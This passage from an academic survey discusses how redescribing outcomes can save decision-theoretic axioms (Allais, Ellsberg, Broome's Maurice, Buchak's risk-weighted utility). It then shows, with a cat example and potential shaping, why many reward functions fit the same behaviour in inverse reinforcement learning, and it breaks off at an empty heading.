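Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, reply that it would be more natural to add the chance of drawing the colour that came up. But then the bets on red and on black again have the same outcome whenever the ball is yellow, and the conflict with the sure-thing principle returns. Bradley's solution therefore depends on which of the two chances one adds, and we can't infer from Ellsberg's choices which one to add.

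### The charge of emptiness

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa set out the regret answer to Allais in 1968 without endorsing it. He complained that its flexibility meant "no longer is zero the same as zero". In 1979 Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson made a similar point about another of Savage's axioms. If theorists redefine outcomes whenever someone seems to break the axiom, the axiom becomes a tautology, so they have to accept that some choices violate it. Amos Tversky had written in 1975 that without constraints on how one interprets outcomes, "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". Baccelli and Mongin quote all three.

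The descriptive half of Tversky's charge holds because a theory that fits every possible choice predicts none. The normative half matters because people also use the axioms to guide and criticise choices. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone who prefers $b$ to $a$, $c$ to $b$, and $a$ to $c$. Transitivity forbids this cycle. But if "$a$ when the alternative is $b$" and "$a$ when the alternative is $c$" are different outcomes, the cycle becomes an ordinary ranking. From worst to best, it runs "$a$ when the alternative is $b$", $b$, $c$, "$a$ when the alternative is $c$". If outcomes are described so finely that none occurs twice, nobody can display a cycle, and advice to avoid cycles rules nothing out. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, credits the philosopher John Broome with seeing that unconstrained redescription has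 this effect. Broome's remedy was a rule for when two outcomes count as different.

When a person's choices appear to violate an axiom, either she is choosing incoherently or the description of the outcomes has left out something she cares about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that an observer can never tell which from choices alone, because there is no end to the things the person might care about. They recommend concluding only that if the description is complete, the choices are incoherent. They also warn against assuming that every inconsistency must hide some further concern.

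### From a label to a theory

Baccelli and Mongin think that rules like Broome's miss other defects. First, redescriptions are often incomplete. Someone who chose A and drew one of balls 1–10 would also have something to regret, since B would have paid 500, but the usual account assigns regret only to ball 11. Second, redescriptions can be logically trivial, in that they stop the axiom from applying to the case, when one would want the axiom to imply the puzzling choice. Baccelli and Mongin also object that redescriptions are unconnected to existing theories of regret, disappointment and menu dependence. They propose developing each redescription into a full theory and checking whether it still saves the axiom.

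For the cake, they use a theory by Bossert and Suzumura in which a social norm forbids some options on each menu, and the revised contraction condition compares only the permitted ones. The norm permits only $x$ from the plate of two, and $x$ or $y$ from the plate of three. The guest takes $y$ from three, but $y$ is not permitted from two, so the revised condition doesn't apply. The theory is complete and connected to the rest of decision theory, but the rescue is still logically trivial. That is less serious than emptiness, because the revised condition can still fail for other choices. With four slices, the norm permits all but the largest. Someone who took $y$ from the four and $x$ from the smallest three would violate the revised condition.

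Bhattacharyya and colleagues have a different objection, that the theory assumes people never break the norm. Someone who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years might take the last mango at a party, though she would leave the last pear.

Walter Bossert handles the tea example by treating each option as a set of possible outcomes. Before the woman hears about the cocaine, "tea" includes both tea with a host who has cocaine at home and tea with one who doesn't. Afterwards it includes only tea with a host who has cocaine. A single ranking explains both decisions if she prefers the uncertain tea to staying away, and staying away to tea with a host she knows has cocaine. The uncertain tea is missing from the second menu, so the contraction condition again holds trivially. Baccelli and Mongin count Sen's examples as a partial success. Naming slices by rank avoids triviality for the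 cake, as shown above, but they set aside a related theory, based on the rule "never choose the uniquely largest", as too specialised.

Allais's case goes worse. Suppose a person minimises her greatest possible regret, where her regret on each ball is the best utility she could have had on that ball minus the utility she gets. With the utilities used earlier, her greatest regret is 0.1 under A, on a ball that would have won 500 under B, and 0.9 under B, on ball 11, so she chooses A. The figures for C and D are also 0.1 and 0.9, so she chooses C, but Allais would choose D. On balls 12–100 the two lotteries in each choice pay the same, so she has no regret on those balls, whatever the shared prize is. The theory respects the sure-thing principle, so it cannot produce Allais's choices. It also undermines the label "0 with regret", because someone who draws ball 11 has missed the same 100 under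 D as under B.

Disappointment instead depends on how a prize compares with what the same lottery might have paid. In a simple version of another of Bell's theories, a prize loses value according to how far it falls below the lottery's average payout. The averages are 100 for A, 139 for B, 11 for C and 50 for D, so getting nothing is more disappointing under B than under D. Baccelli and Mongin judge each lottery by its worst result and conclude that this person would choose A and D. But that test favours C over D, because zero is only 11 below C's average and 50 below D's.

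Averaging over all the results does give Allais's choices. Suppose a person's utility for a prize is its square root, minus a quarter of the square root of any shortfall from the average. A is worth 10 and B about 9.72, while D is worth about 0.65 and C about 0.36. This person violates the sure-thing principle as applied to money. Changing the shared prize from 100 to 0 lowers B's average from 139 to 50, which makes a zero on ball 11 less disappointing.

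Baccelli and Mongin therefore conclude that a developed theory can either save the principle or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both. This is right if outcomes are amounts of money. But the figures just given are also ordinary expected utilities if "nothing, when the average was 139" counts as an outcome. No axiom fails under that description, though saving the axioms this way is again logically trivial.

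Mongin and Baccelli raise a further difficulty by splitting the lotteries into two stages. The first stage of both B and D gives an 11% chance of a second draw, which pays 500 with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Anyone who reaches the second draw faces the same odds and prizes in both lotteries, so Mongin and Baccelli see no reason why getting zero should hurt under B but not under D. But expected utility theory treats the two-stage lotteries as equivalent to the originals, and in those, under the redescription, zero does hurt under B but not under D. Their argument assumes that people forget how good their prospects were at the start, and someone who remembers might well feel worse after losing with B.

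Ellsberg's case comes closest to success. Number the balls so that ball 1 is red and balls 2 and 3 are each black or yellow, which gives four possible urns. In second-order expected utility theory, a person works out the expected utility of a bet for each urn, applies a curve to the results, and then averages over the urns. Let winning have utility 1, the curve be the square root, and all urns and balls be equally likely. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3 in every urn, so its value is about 0.58. A bet on black wins with probability 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 or 0, depending on the urn, so its value is about 0.49. The value of "black or yellow" is about 0.82, and that of "red or yellow" is about 0.80. The theory therefore implies both of Ellsberg's preferences, and the sure-thing principle holds non-trivially at each level. But the theory refines the description of states of the world and leaves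 outcomes as amounts of money. It also gives up expected utility for the two levels taken together.

### What counts as utility

Many philosophers deny that money or cake was ever the right description of the outcomes. Thoma quotes Savage's definition of an outcome, "everything that might happen to the person", and reports the philosopher James Joyce's rule that an outcome is underspecified if some circumstance would make a person strictly prefer one version of it to another. The guest would rather have slice $y$ when it is not the largest, so "slice $y$" did not fully describe an outcome for her. Joyce's rule makes decision problems enormous, and he accepts that real people use simplified versions. He thinks this is rational to the extent that they have good reason to believe the full problem would give the same answer.

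The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz takes this side in a blog post, *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, where he says the disagreement is largely verbal. Economists use "utility" for a function of material goods because they want to derive regularities in consumer behaviour, such as the law of demand. Philosophers use it for everything an agent ultimately cares about, which may include safety, fairness and regret. Paul Weirich and James Dreier had already argued that the alleged counterexamples disappear once outcomes are described finely enough to distinguish, say, a sum won in a gamble from the same sum received for certain.

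Schwarz accepts that any behaviour fits the philosophers' theory, and thinks it should. One can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way, and the indicator reward describes such an agent. He therefore rejects any non-trivial limit on redescription. He also denies that the approach is unsystematic. It follows the general rule that an outcome is everything that would be the case if the agent acted in a certain way, which he considers no less principled than counting only goods. He finds the theories of regret and disappointment too restrictive about goals to be of much interest for his purposes.

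This answers the charge that redescription is an ad hoc repair, but it concedes Tversky's point about prediction, since anyone who wants to predict choices has to add restrictions somewhere. Schwarz would keep the rule of maximising expected utility and restrict the utility function. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) supports the simple rule on the grounds that a person who violates expected utility theory has preferences among acts that don't line up with her own estimates of their value. Mongin and Baccelli prefer to keep outcomes as sums of money and put regret or disappointment into how a person evaluates them. They call it "utterly unpractical" to build a theory on outcomes such as "100 with regret".

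The square-root formula for Allais's choices could give the utility of a fine outcome (a prize together with its shortfall), with the person maximising expected utility as usual. It could also be an unusual rule for evaluating lotteries over money. Both readings predict the same choice from every set of lotteries, so we could not tell them apart from any record of choices between lotteries.

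## Rules for when two outcomes count as different

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome imagines a man called Maurice who is choosing a holiday. Between staying at home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays at home, because sightseeing bores him. Between Rome and mountaineering, he chooses Rome, because mountains frighten him. But between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over mountaineering, because visiting Rome seems cultured to him. Philosophers have been arguing about the example since.

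Let $H$, $R$ and $M$ be home, Rome and mountaineering, and let $a\succ b$ mean that Maurice prefers $a$ to $b$. His preferences run in a circle, $H\succ R\succ M\succ H$, which transitivity forbids. The circle disappears if home is two outcomes, $H_R$ (home after turning down Rome) and $H_M$ (home after turning down the mountains):

$$H_R\succ R\succ M\succ H_M.$$

Maurice's explanation makes the split look reasonable, but the same split would work for a man with no explanation. Several philosophers have therefore looked for a rule that allows some splits and forbids others.

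### Three rules

Baccelli and Mongin discuss three, following a classification by the philosopher Lara Buchak:

- Broome: two outcomes are different if and only if some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier.
- James Dreier (1996): two outcomes are different if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other.
- Philip Pettit (1991): two outcomes are different if and only if they differ in a property that the agent wants or wants to avoid.

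Broome stated his rule himself, while Buchak worked out Dreier's and Pettit's from less explicit passages.

If Maurice means what he says and his pride is reasonable, all three rules let him count staying home as two outcomes. The rules give different results when his reasons change. Filipović gives a variant in which Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Dreier raises the possibility that Maurice has no reason and hasn't noticed that his preferences are circular. The table shows whether $H_R$ and $H_M$ count as different in each case.

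| Why he prefers mountaineering to home | Broome's rule | Dreier's rule | Pettit's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying at home would be cowardly | Yes, if it really would be | Yes | Yes |
| He would feel silly watching the documentary | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| No reason; he hasn't noticed the circle | Yes, if staying at home would be cowardly | No | No |

Broome's rule is hard to apply because "rational" is ambiguous, as Baccelli and Mongin point out. In a thin sense, a preference is rational if it coheres with the agent's other preferences, so pride only has to make sense of Maurice's choices. In a thick sense, pride must also be a good thing to act on here. Broome ties justifiers to goodness, which suggests the thick sense, in which a difference counts if it makes the outcome better or worse. Even the original case is then open to dispute. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation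 of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, thinks both ways of staying at home are the same outcome under the rule, while Filipović thinks they are different outcomes if refusing the mountains really is cowardly.

Filipović suspects that Broome would reject the documentary as a justifier, but sees a problem either way. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to say why other feelings about the rejected option shouldn't, and Broome would need a list of permitted feelings. If it doesn't count, Maurice has to ignore something that matters to him, and it is unclear what he would gain by being rational in that sense.

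Dreier objects that under Broome's rule we attribute to the unobservant Maurice a reason he doesn't have (last row of the table). Dreier argues that a preference that could rationalise someone's choices may not be one she holds, in which case her apparent violation of an axiom "might be a real violation". Baccelli and Mongin agree. We can cite politeness to clear Sen's guest at the cake plate of inconsistency only if politeness was her actual motive.

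Pettit's rule rests on the idea that people want things for the properties they think those things have. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to go to the cinema tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, who hopes to spend the evening with him. He both wants and doesn't want the same outcome, because it has one property he likes and another he dislikes. Pettit concluded that decision theory alone cannot determine which outcomes are the same, and must rely on everyday psychology for that.

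Baccelli and Mongin doubt that Pettit's rule is separate from Dreier's, since the properties Maurice cares about are his reasons for preferring one outcome to another. But if $H_R$ and $H_M$ differed in two ways that mattered to Maurice and balanced exactly, only Pettit's rule would count them as different. His choices would still be the same under either rule, because the two outcomes would have the same utility.

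Properties have a practical advantage because they recur in other choices. Someone who knows that Maurice hates to look cowardly can guess what he'll do if a friend dares him to swim in a cold lake. Knowing only that he dislikes "home when the alternative was mountaineering" wouldn't help them predict this.

### Asking the traveller

To apply Dreier's rule, one has to know whether Maurice prefers $H_R$ to $H_M$. He can never choose between them, since $H_R$ is staying home when the alternative is Rome and $H_M$ is staying home when the alternative is mountaineering. The four outcomes make six pairs, and Maurice can face a real choice within only three of them: $H_R$ and $R$, $R$ and $M$, and $M$ and $H_M$. Dreier calls preferences about the other three non-practical.

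These non-practical preferences keep transitivity from being empty. Maurice prefers $H_R$ to $R$ and $R$ to $M$, so transitivity requires him to prefer $H_R$ to $M$. Dreier thinks Maurice can check whether he does by imagining that staying at home involved no cowardice and asking whether he would still rather go climbing. If he would, his preferences are circular again, $H_R\succ R\succ M\succ H_R$, and he is irrational after all.

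However, no observer could find a circle in Maurice's choices if home, Rome and mountaineering are each split according to the alternative. There are then six outcomes and 15 pairs, but Maurice could actually choose between the outcomes in only three of those pairs. With ten holidays, there are 4,005 pairs and only 45 such choices. No two of these choices share an outcome, so they cannot form a circle, whatever Maurice does.

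Filipović accepts that people can have preferences of this kind and cites Savage's version of expected utility theory as a precedent. That theory assumes preferences about acts that lead to the same outcome whatever happens, although hardly anyone ever gets to choose such an act. For example, it would require a preference about an act certain to bring "nothing, with regret at having gambled", even though that regret makes no sense without a gamble.

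Dreier suggests asking Maurice whether he goes hiking because of how it compares with staying at home in particular. Baccelli and Mongin think this could work in simple cases, but they say the answer would have to establish both whether the person distinguishes the outcomes as the theorist does and whether she ranks them as the theorist supposes. For example, the guest at the cake plate might know exactly what good manners require and ignore them.

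Allais's lotteries are harder because the theorist invented the split between "0 with regret" and "0 without regret", and the chooser may not even understand it. She may well say that she turned down the riskier lottery because she would have regretted losing, but regret could influence her in several ways, not all of which make it part of the outcome. Baccelli and Mongin don't expect experiments to work better than asking people. They still prefer Dreier's rule, but when asking is impractical they would use Broome's as a stand-in, charitably assuming that if a plausible reason would make sense of someone's choices, it is her actual reason.

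Mamou doubts that even a truthful answer would settle the matter. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, so she chooses home over Rome. Nothing here suggests that she would prefer $H_R$ to $M$, yet her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Mamou concludes that passing Dreier's test isn't necessary for being rational.

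The example shows that the test has to be applied to the right outcome. In Mauricette's case, Rome needs to be split into Rome after turning down the mountains ($R_M$) and Rome after turning down home ($R_H$). Her ranking is then $R_M\succ M\succ H\succ R_H$, and the test should be applied to her preference between $R_M$ and home. Mamou anticipates this answer and objects that Mauricette would have to check every such imaginary comparison before she could call herself rational. An observer also has a problem, because they cannot tell from the three choices which holiday to split.

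Mamou's second traveller, Alanis, is less convincing. She is like Mauricette, except that she prefers $H_R$ to skiing because she is so relieved not to be homesick in Rome. Mamou says that she passes the test for the wrong reason. But her relief is a real preference about staying at home, and $H_R\succ R\succ M\succ H_M$ is a consistent ranking for her as well as for Maurice.

### Broome's argument against the moderate Humean

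Broome used Maurice to attack a popular view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference can be irrational, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratch on one's finger. An extreme Humean adds no further constraints, while a moderate Humean holds that some combinations of preferences are irrational. For example, someone who prefers the result of $A$ to the result of $B$, and doesn't care about the actions themselves, should not prefer $B$ to $A$. Transitivity is another such constraint, and the axioms of decision theory include others.

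The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. A moderate Humean holds that axioms such as transitivity constrain people's practical preferences, meaning preferences between things they could choose between.
2. If people may split outcomes however they like, any practical preferences satisfy transitivity.
3. Transitivity therefore constrains practical preferences only if something blocks some of the splits.
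4. Blocking a split takes a rational requirement of indifference, which forbids anyone to prefer one of the two outcomes to the other.
5. Such a requirement is a claim about what is worth wanting, because it condemns a preference on its own, however well it fits with the person's other preferences.
6. A Humean cannot accept a claim of that kind.

Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

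Broome argues that step 4 is not too strong, because requiring indifference between $H_R$ and $H_M$ amounts to the same thing as forbidding the split. If they are one outcome, Maurice's preferences are circular. If they are two outcomes but he must be indifferent between them, then $H_R\succ R\succ M\succ H_M$ still leads back to the start, because $H_M$ is exactly as good as $H_R$. Under either rule, the difference between them must count as giving him no reason to prefer one.

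Dreier rejects step 4. He thinks two outcomes can't be split if the agent in fact has no preference between them, whether or not she is required to have none. Filipović tests this with an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a good return on shares. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because his feelings about each share depend on which other share he is comparing it with. He hates the idea of Fiat next to Volkswagen but likes it next to Renault. He could easily have all the non-practical preferences that Dreier asks for, and he would then pass the test even though his preferences seem circular. Dreier's rule isn't empty, because people with no such feelings fail the test, but nearly anyone who has some will pass.

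Mamou rejects step 6. He argues that decision theorists always assume their starting description contains everything the agent cares about. They can say whether her preferences are consistent under that description, but they take no position on whether the description is right. Maurice therefore cannot use both descriptions at once. He is irrational if he cares only about home, Rome and mountaineering, but not if he also cares about cowardice. Choosing between the descriptions requires a separate theory, and a moderate Humean can accept limits on redescription in that theory without contradicting anything she believes about preferences.

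In a well-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people that a disease would kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the same certain option was worded as 400 people dying, most preferred the gamble. These choices are usually judged inconsistent. Mamou points out that this judgement assumes "200 are saved" and "400 die" are the same outcome to the people choosing.

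His reply protects the moderate Humean in a narrow sense, but it moves Broome's question to the separate theory, where he admits an argument against Humeans might still succeed. Herb would insist that the pairing of shares matters to him, so a complete description of what he cares about would include it. If the separate theory is based on Herb's interests, his preferences count as rational. If it overrules them, it includes the judgement about value that Humeans wanted to avoid. Filipović argues that every rule faces this choice. If the agent's own interests determine both which outcomes are different and how good they are, almost any circular preferences can be explained away, but if something else determines this, rationality requires more than consistency.

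Another possible solution is Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the value of an option doesn't depend on how finely one divides it. The value of staying at home is the average of its values with and without cowardice, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose home is worth 3 without cowardice and 0 with it, Rome is worth 2 and mountaineering 1. If Maurice thought cowardice as likely as not, home would be worth 1.5 and his preferences wouldn't be circular. But he knows which alternative he is turning down, so cowardice has probability 0 and home is worth 3 when the alternative is Rome, while cowardice has probability 1 and home is worth 0 when it is mountaineering. He therefore makes the same three choices as before, and Mamou is right that Jeffrey's theory doesn't settle whether they are rational.

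### Too many utility functions, or none

The same problem arises for choices between gambles. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Buchak proposed risk-weighted expected utility. To value a gamble, one starts with the utility of its worst prize and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function $r(p)$ of its probability $p$ rather than by $p$ itself. A cautious person might have $r(p)=p^2$, so that a 50% chance of doing better counts for only 25%. If she gives 500 million francs a utility of 1, 100 million a utility of 0.5 and nothing a utility of 0, Allais's lottery A is worth 0.5 to her and B about 0.495, while C is worth about 0.006 and D 0.010. She therefore makes Allais's choices, A and D, and we don't need to add regret to the outcomes to account for them.

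Someone who wants to keep ordinary expected utility has to redescribe her outcomes, and Buchak argues that this leads to a dilemma. If the outcomes stay coarse, there may be no utility function that fits. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) describes a person who makes Allais's choices although she cares only about the money in an outcome. For her, getting nothing is equally bad after any lottery, so Dreier's rule forbids treating it as a different outcome depending on the lottery, and no utility function on amounts of money can produce her choices.

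If the description of an outcome includes the gamble it came from, far too many utility functions fit a person's preferences. Suppose someone prefers a bet that pays £100 on heads and nothing on tails to a certain £40. Let the £40 have utility 1 and the bet have utility 2. If she thinks heads has probability 1/2, "£100 from this bet" and "nothing from this bet" could have utilities 4 and 0, or 0 and 4. If she thinks heads has probability 1/10, they could have utilities 20 and 0. Buchak calls this belief and desire proliferation. It makes prediction impossible, because the outcomes of any other bet are new and could have any utilities.

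Richard Pettigrew defends redescription in *Buchak on risk and rationality III*. He attaches utilities to pairs of a prize and the gamble it came from, and requires each to equal the utility of the same prize received for certain, multiplied by a factor that depends on $r$ and the gamble's probabilities. For a fair coin toss and $r(p)=p^2$, the factor is 1.5 for the smaller prize and 0.5 for the larger. Prizes with utilities of 1 and 4 when received for certain therefore have utilities of 1.5 and 2 as results of the toss. The toss's expected utility is then 1.75, which is also its value in Buchak's theory, $1+0.25\times 3$.

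Pettigrew finds these numbers natural. A cautious person who wins the smaller prize knows she was sure of at least that much and had a chance of more, and if she wins the larger one, she knows she was lucky. He shows that, with this restriction, anyone whose preferences satisfy Buchak's axioms has a single probability function. Her fine utilities are also unique once one chooses the unit and zero point for prizes received for certain.

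However, the zero point matters more than usual. If we add 4 to the value of every certain prize, her choices stay the same. But the smaller and larger prizes are now worth 5 and 8 for certain, and 7.5 and 4 as results of the toss, so the smaller prize has become the better result. Pettigrew's utilities therefore predict her choices between gambles but don't determine which way she would like the coin to land.

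Buchak also objects that decision theory is about choosing means to ends, and that a utility for "£50 from the coin toss" mixes the two. Pettigrew answers that people may care about the act as well as the result, since it isn't irrational to think a death worse if one caused it, an example he takes from Bernard Williams. He adds that the prize received for certain can still serve as the end, because the utilities of the pairs are calculated from it.

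Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that expected utility theory cannot capture the preferences of people who follow her rule, and that those people are rational. The disagreement is about whether such a person wants different things or pursues the same things differently. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* leaves open the related question of whether a person's ends include attitudes to gambles or only attitudes to what the gambles lead to. As with the square-root formula for Allais's choices, no record of choices between gambles could answer that question.

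### Giving up universal axioms

Filipović prefers to keep outcomes coarse and give up the idea that everyone's preferences must always be transitive. He proposes that an outcome is something a person can choose, exchange and end up with, whatever the alternatives were. "Home" is therefore one outcome, and Maurice's preferences really are circular. An outcome can still include some of its past. A stolen $100 and a gift of $100 are different outcomes, because the difference doesn't depend on what else was on offer.

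One argument for coarse outcomes comes from the money pump, a standard defence of transitivity. Suppose Maurice has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays £10 to swap it for Rome and another £10 to stay at home instead. When someone offers him mountaineering again, staying at home would be cowardly, so he pays a third £10 to go. He now has his original trip and has lost £30. Treating staying at home as a different outcome when it is cowardly makes his preferences transitive, but he still loses the money.

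Broome thinks the last trade is unfair because the offer turns $H_R$ into $H_M$, as if someone had stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader uses no trick and knows nothing that Maurice doesn't. If transitivity is supposed to protect people from losing money in this way, it has to apply to the things they trade, which are described coarsely.

Filipović doesn't conclude that Maurice must change his preferences. A review of more than 100 studies by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig found no evidence that people who violate the axioms fall victim to money pumps. Maurice could also follow a different rule, such as taking the first holiday that is good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. If all three holidays are good enough, he takes whichever comes up first and never trades it. This stops the pump, but only because his preferences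 among the three no longer affect what he does. Filipović would judge such rules by how well they perform in a given environment, and accept transitivity only where it helps. He also says that much work remains on which rules suit which situations.

Maurice, Mauricette and the Maurice who never noticed his circle all make the same three choices. To decide which of them is inconsistent, an observer using Broome's rule has to judge whether cowardice and homesickness are good reasons for a preference. Dreier's rule requires knowing what each of them would choose if impossible options were available, and Pettit's requires knowing which feature of the rejected holiday put them off. On Filipović's proposal all three have circular preferences, but the observer has to decide whether that is a fault when people choose holidays. Armstrong and Mindermann call what an observer has to add in a similar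 position "normative assumptions", and nothing in the three choices favours one such assumption over another.

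## How many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even when an observer has decided how finely to describe outcomes, knows how the environment works, and knows exactly what the agent does in every state. Researchers have worked out the full set of reward functions that fit, which depends on how the observer describes outcomes and how reliably the agent picks the best action.

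Suppose a cat is always in either the kitchen or the garden. On every turn it stays where it is or goes through the cat flap to the other place. The discount factor is 0.9.

### A cat that makes no mistakes

Suppose the cat always takes the best action, and its policy is to be in the kitchen. It stays if it is there and comes in if it is outside. Ng and Russell's paper of 2000 gives the condition that a reward on states must meet to make such a policy optimal. Let $R$ be the list of rewards, $P_\pi$ the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and $P_a$ the matrix for an agent that takes action $a$ everywhere. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$, no entry of the following list is negative:

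$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R .$$

The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the value of each state under the policy. The condition therefore means that, in every state, the policy's action leads to states at least as valuable on average as those any other action would lead to. For the cat, it reduces to $R(\text{kitchen})\ge R(\text{garden})$, which half of all possible pairs of rewards satisfy. If the cat's policy were always to stay where it was, only equal rewards in the kitchen and the garden would fit.

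*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) states the condition geometrically for rewards on states and actions. It represents a policy by its occupancy measure $d$, which records how much discounted time the agent spends taking each action in each state. A policy's total reward is then $r^\top d$, and a reward $r$ fits the observed $d_e$ if $r^\top(d_e-d)\ge 0$ for every occupancy measure $d$ that some policy could produce. The paper allows only rewards that are non-negative and add up to 1, which removes the arbitrary scale. The rewards that fit then form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The cat has four state-action rewards, so the possible rewards fill a tetrahedron, and the inequalities from its kitchen policy cut the tetrahedron with two planes. The remaining region still has volume because a perfect agent's behaviour yields only inequalities.

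Rearranging the Bellman equation shows what is missing. Any reward that makes a policy optimal has the form

$$R(s,a)=v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')-p(s,a),$$

where $v$ is the value function and $p(s,a)$ is what the agent would lose by taking action $a$. This penalty is zero for optimal actions and positive for all others. An observer who watches a perfect agent learns which penalties are zero, but learns nothing about the size of the others, and nothing about $v$. With $v=0$ and every other penalty equal to 1, the formula gives the earlier reward of 0 and $-1$.

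Ng and Russell chose among the reward functions that fit the same behaviour by picking the one that best separates the policy from the alternatives. Rawat and Rust note that Ramachandran and Amir (2007) later showed that this choice amounts to assuming in advance that most rewards are zero.

### A cat that makes some mistakes

Now suppose the cat is a softmax agent with $\lambda=1$, and from either place it ends its turn in the kitchen 80% of the time. We can infer the size of the penalties from how often it makes mistakes, because mistakes with larger penalties are rarer. The penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $-\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the log-policy reward with its sign reversed, so only $v$ remains unknown.

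Cao and colleagues proved that the policy puts no limits on $v$ at all. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward on states and actions has $\pi$ as its softmax policy and $v$ as its value function:

$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

There can be only one because the softmax formula is equivalent to $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$. If $V=v$, the only unknown is $R$, and solving for it gives the formula above.

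It remains to check that this reward really does produce $v$ and $\pi$. If future states have the values $v$, then each action is worth $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$, and the smoothed maximum over actions is

$$\lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{v(s)/\lambda}=v(s)+\lambda\log 1=v(s).$$

So $v$ solves the soft Bellman equation. Cao and colleagues show that it is the only solution by considering the difference between the true value function and $v$. The smallest difference across states is at least $\gamma$ times itself, so it cannot be negative, and the largest is at most $\gamma$ times itself, so it cannot be positive. The difference is therefore zero in every state, and the softmax formula returns $\pi$.

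Here are the rewards that three choices of $v$ give for the same cat:

| $v$(kitchen), $v$(garden) | Stay in kitchen | Leave kitchen | Stay in garden | Leave garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| 10, 0 | 0.78 | 8.39 | −1.61 | −9.22 |
| 17.63, 16.09 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0 | 0 |

The cat behaves identically under all three reward functions. The top row is the log-policy reward. Under the middle row, the cat gets far more reward for leaving the kitchen than for staying, but it stays 80% of the time because it would lose 9.22 in reward by coming back in. Under the bottom row, it likes being in the kitchen.

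Algorithms have to choose a row. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly choose a constant $v$, which amounts to assuming that the agent is myopic, since an agent has no reason to look ahead if every place is worth the same. Belomestny and colleagues use a least-squares criterion instead.

### Potential shaping

The middle row subtracts 9 from the top row's reward for every turn that ends in the kitchen and adds 10 for every turn that begins there. The 10 comes one turn after the 9 is subtracted, so at a discount factor of 0.9 the two cancel exactly. The change therefore never affects the cat's total discounted reward, unless the cat starts in the kitchen and receives the first 10 without an earlier subtraction.

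This is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, and the new reward is

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The extra terms cancel in pairs when added up along any path, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total from that state therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this holds for any transition probabilities. In Cao and colleagues' theorem, the potential is $-v$.

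The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar separately proved the same result in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice models, which describe decisions such as which job offer a worker accepts. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, states both results as one theorem: two rewards on states and actions give the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, averaged over the next state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains why. A softmax policy depends only on the differences between the values of the actions available in a state, so raising all those values by the same amount doesn't change the policy.

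The "only if" part fails for a perfect agent in a known environment, as Cao and colleagues note. Lowering the reward for an action that this agent never takes also leaves its behaviour unchanged, but it would change how often a softmax agent takes that action.

### Counting before and after a split

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward on states and actions consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy gives $n(k-1)$ independent constraints, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves $n$ free dimensions, one for each value $v(s)$. The cat example has two states and two actions, so there are 4 unknown rewards, 2 constraints and 2 free dimensions. One of these dimensions is only a constant added to every reward.

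If the observer also records whether the cat has just arrived in its present place, stayed for one turn, or stayed for two or more, each state splits into three, making six states. There are now 12 unknown rewards and 6 facts, which leaves 6 free dimensions. The reward is less determined than before, even though the observer has three times as many facts.

The free share of the unknowns is always one in $k$, or half when there are two actions, however finely the observer divides the states. But the number of free dimensions grows without limit as the states are divided more finely. Cao and colleagues show that the same formula holds over a fixed number of turns. For ten turns at the junction described earlier, with a separate state for each of the 1,023 possible histories, there are 2,046 unknown rewards and 1,023 free dimensions.

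### What a limit on refinement rules out

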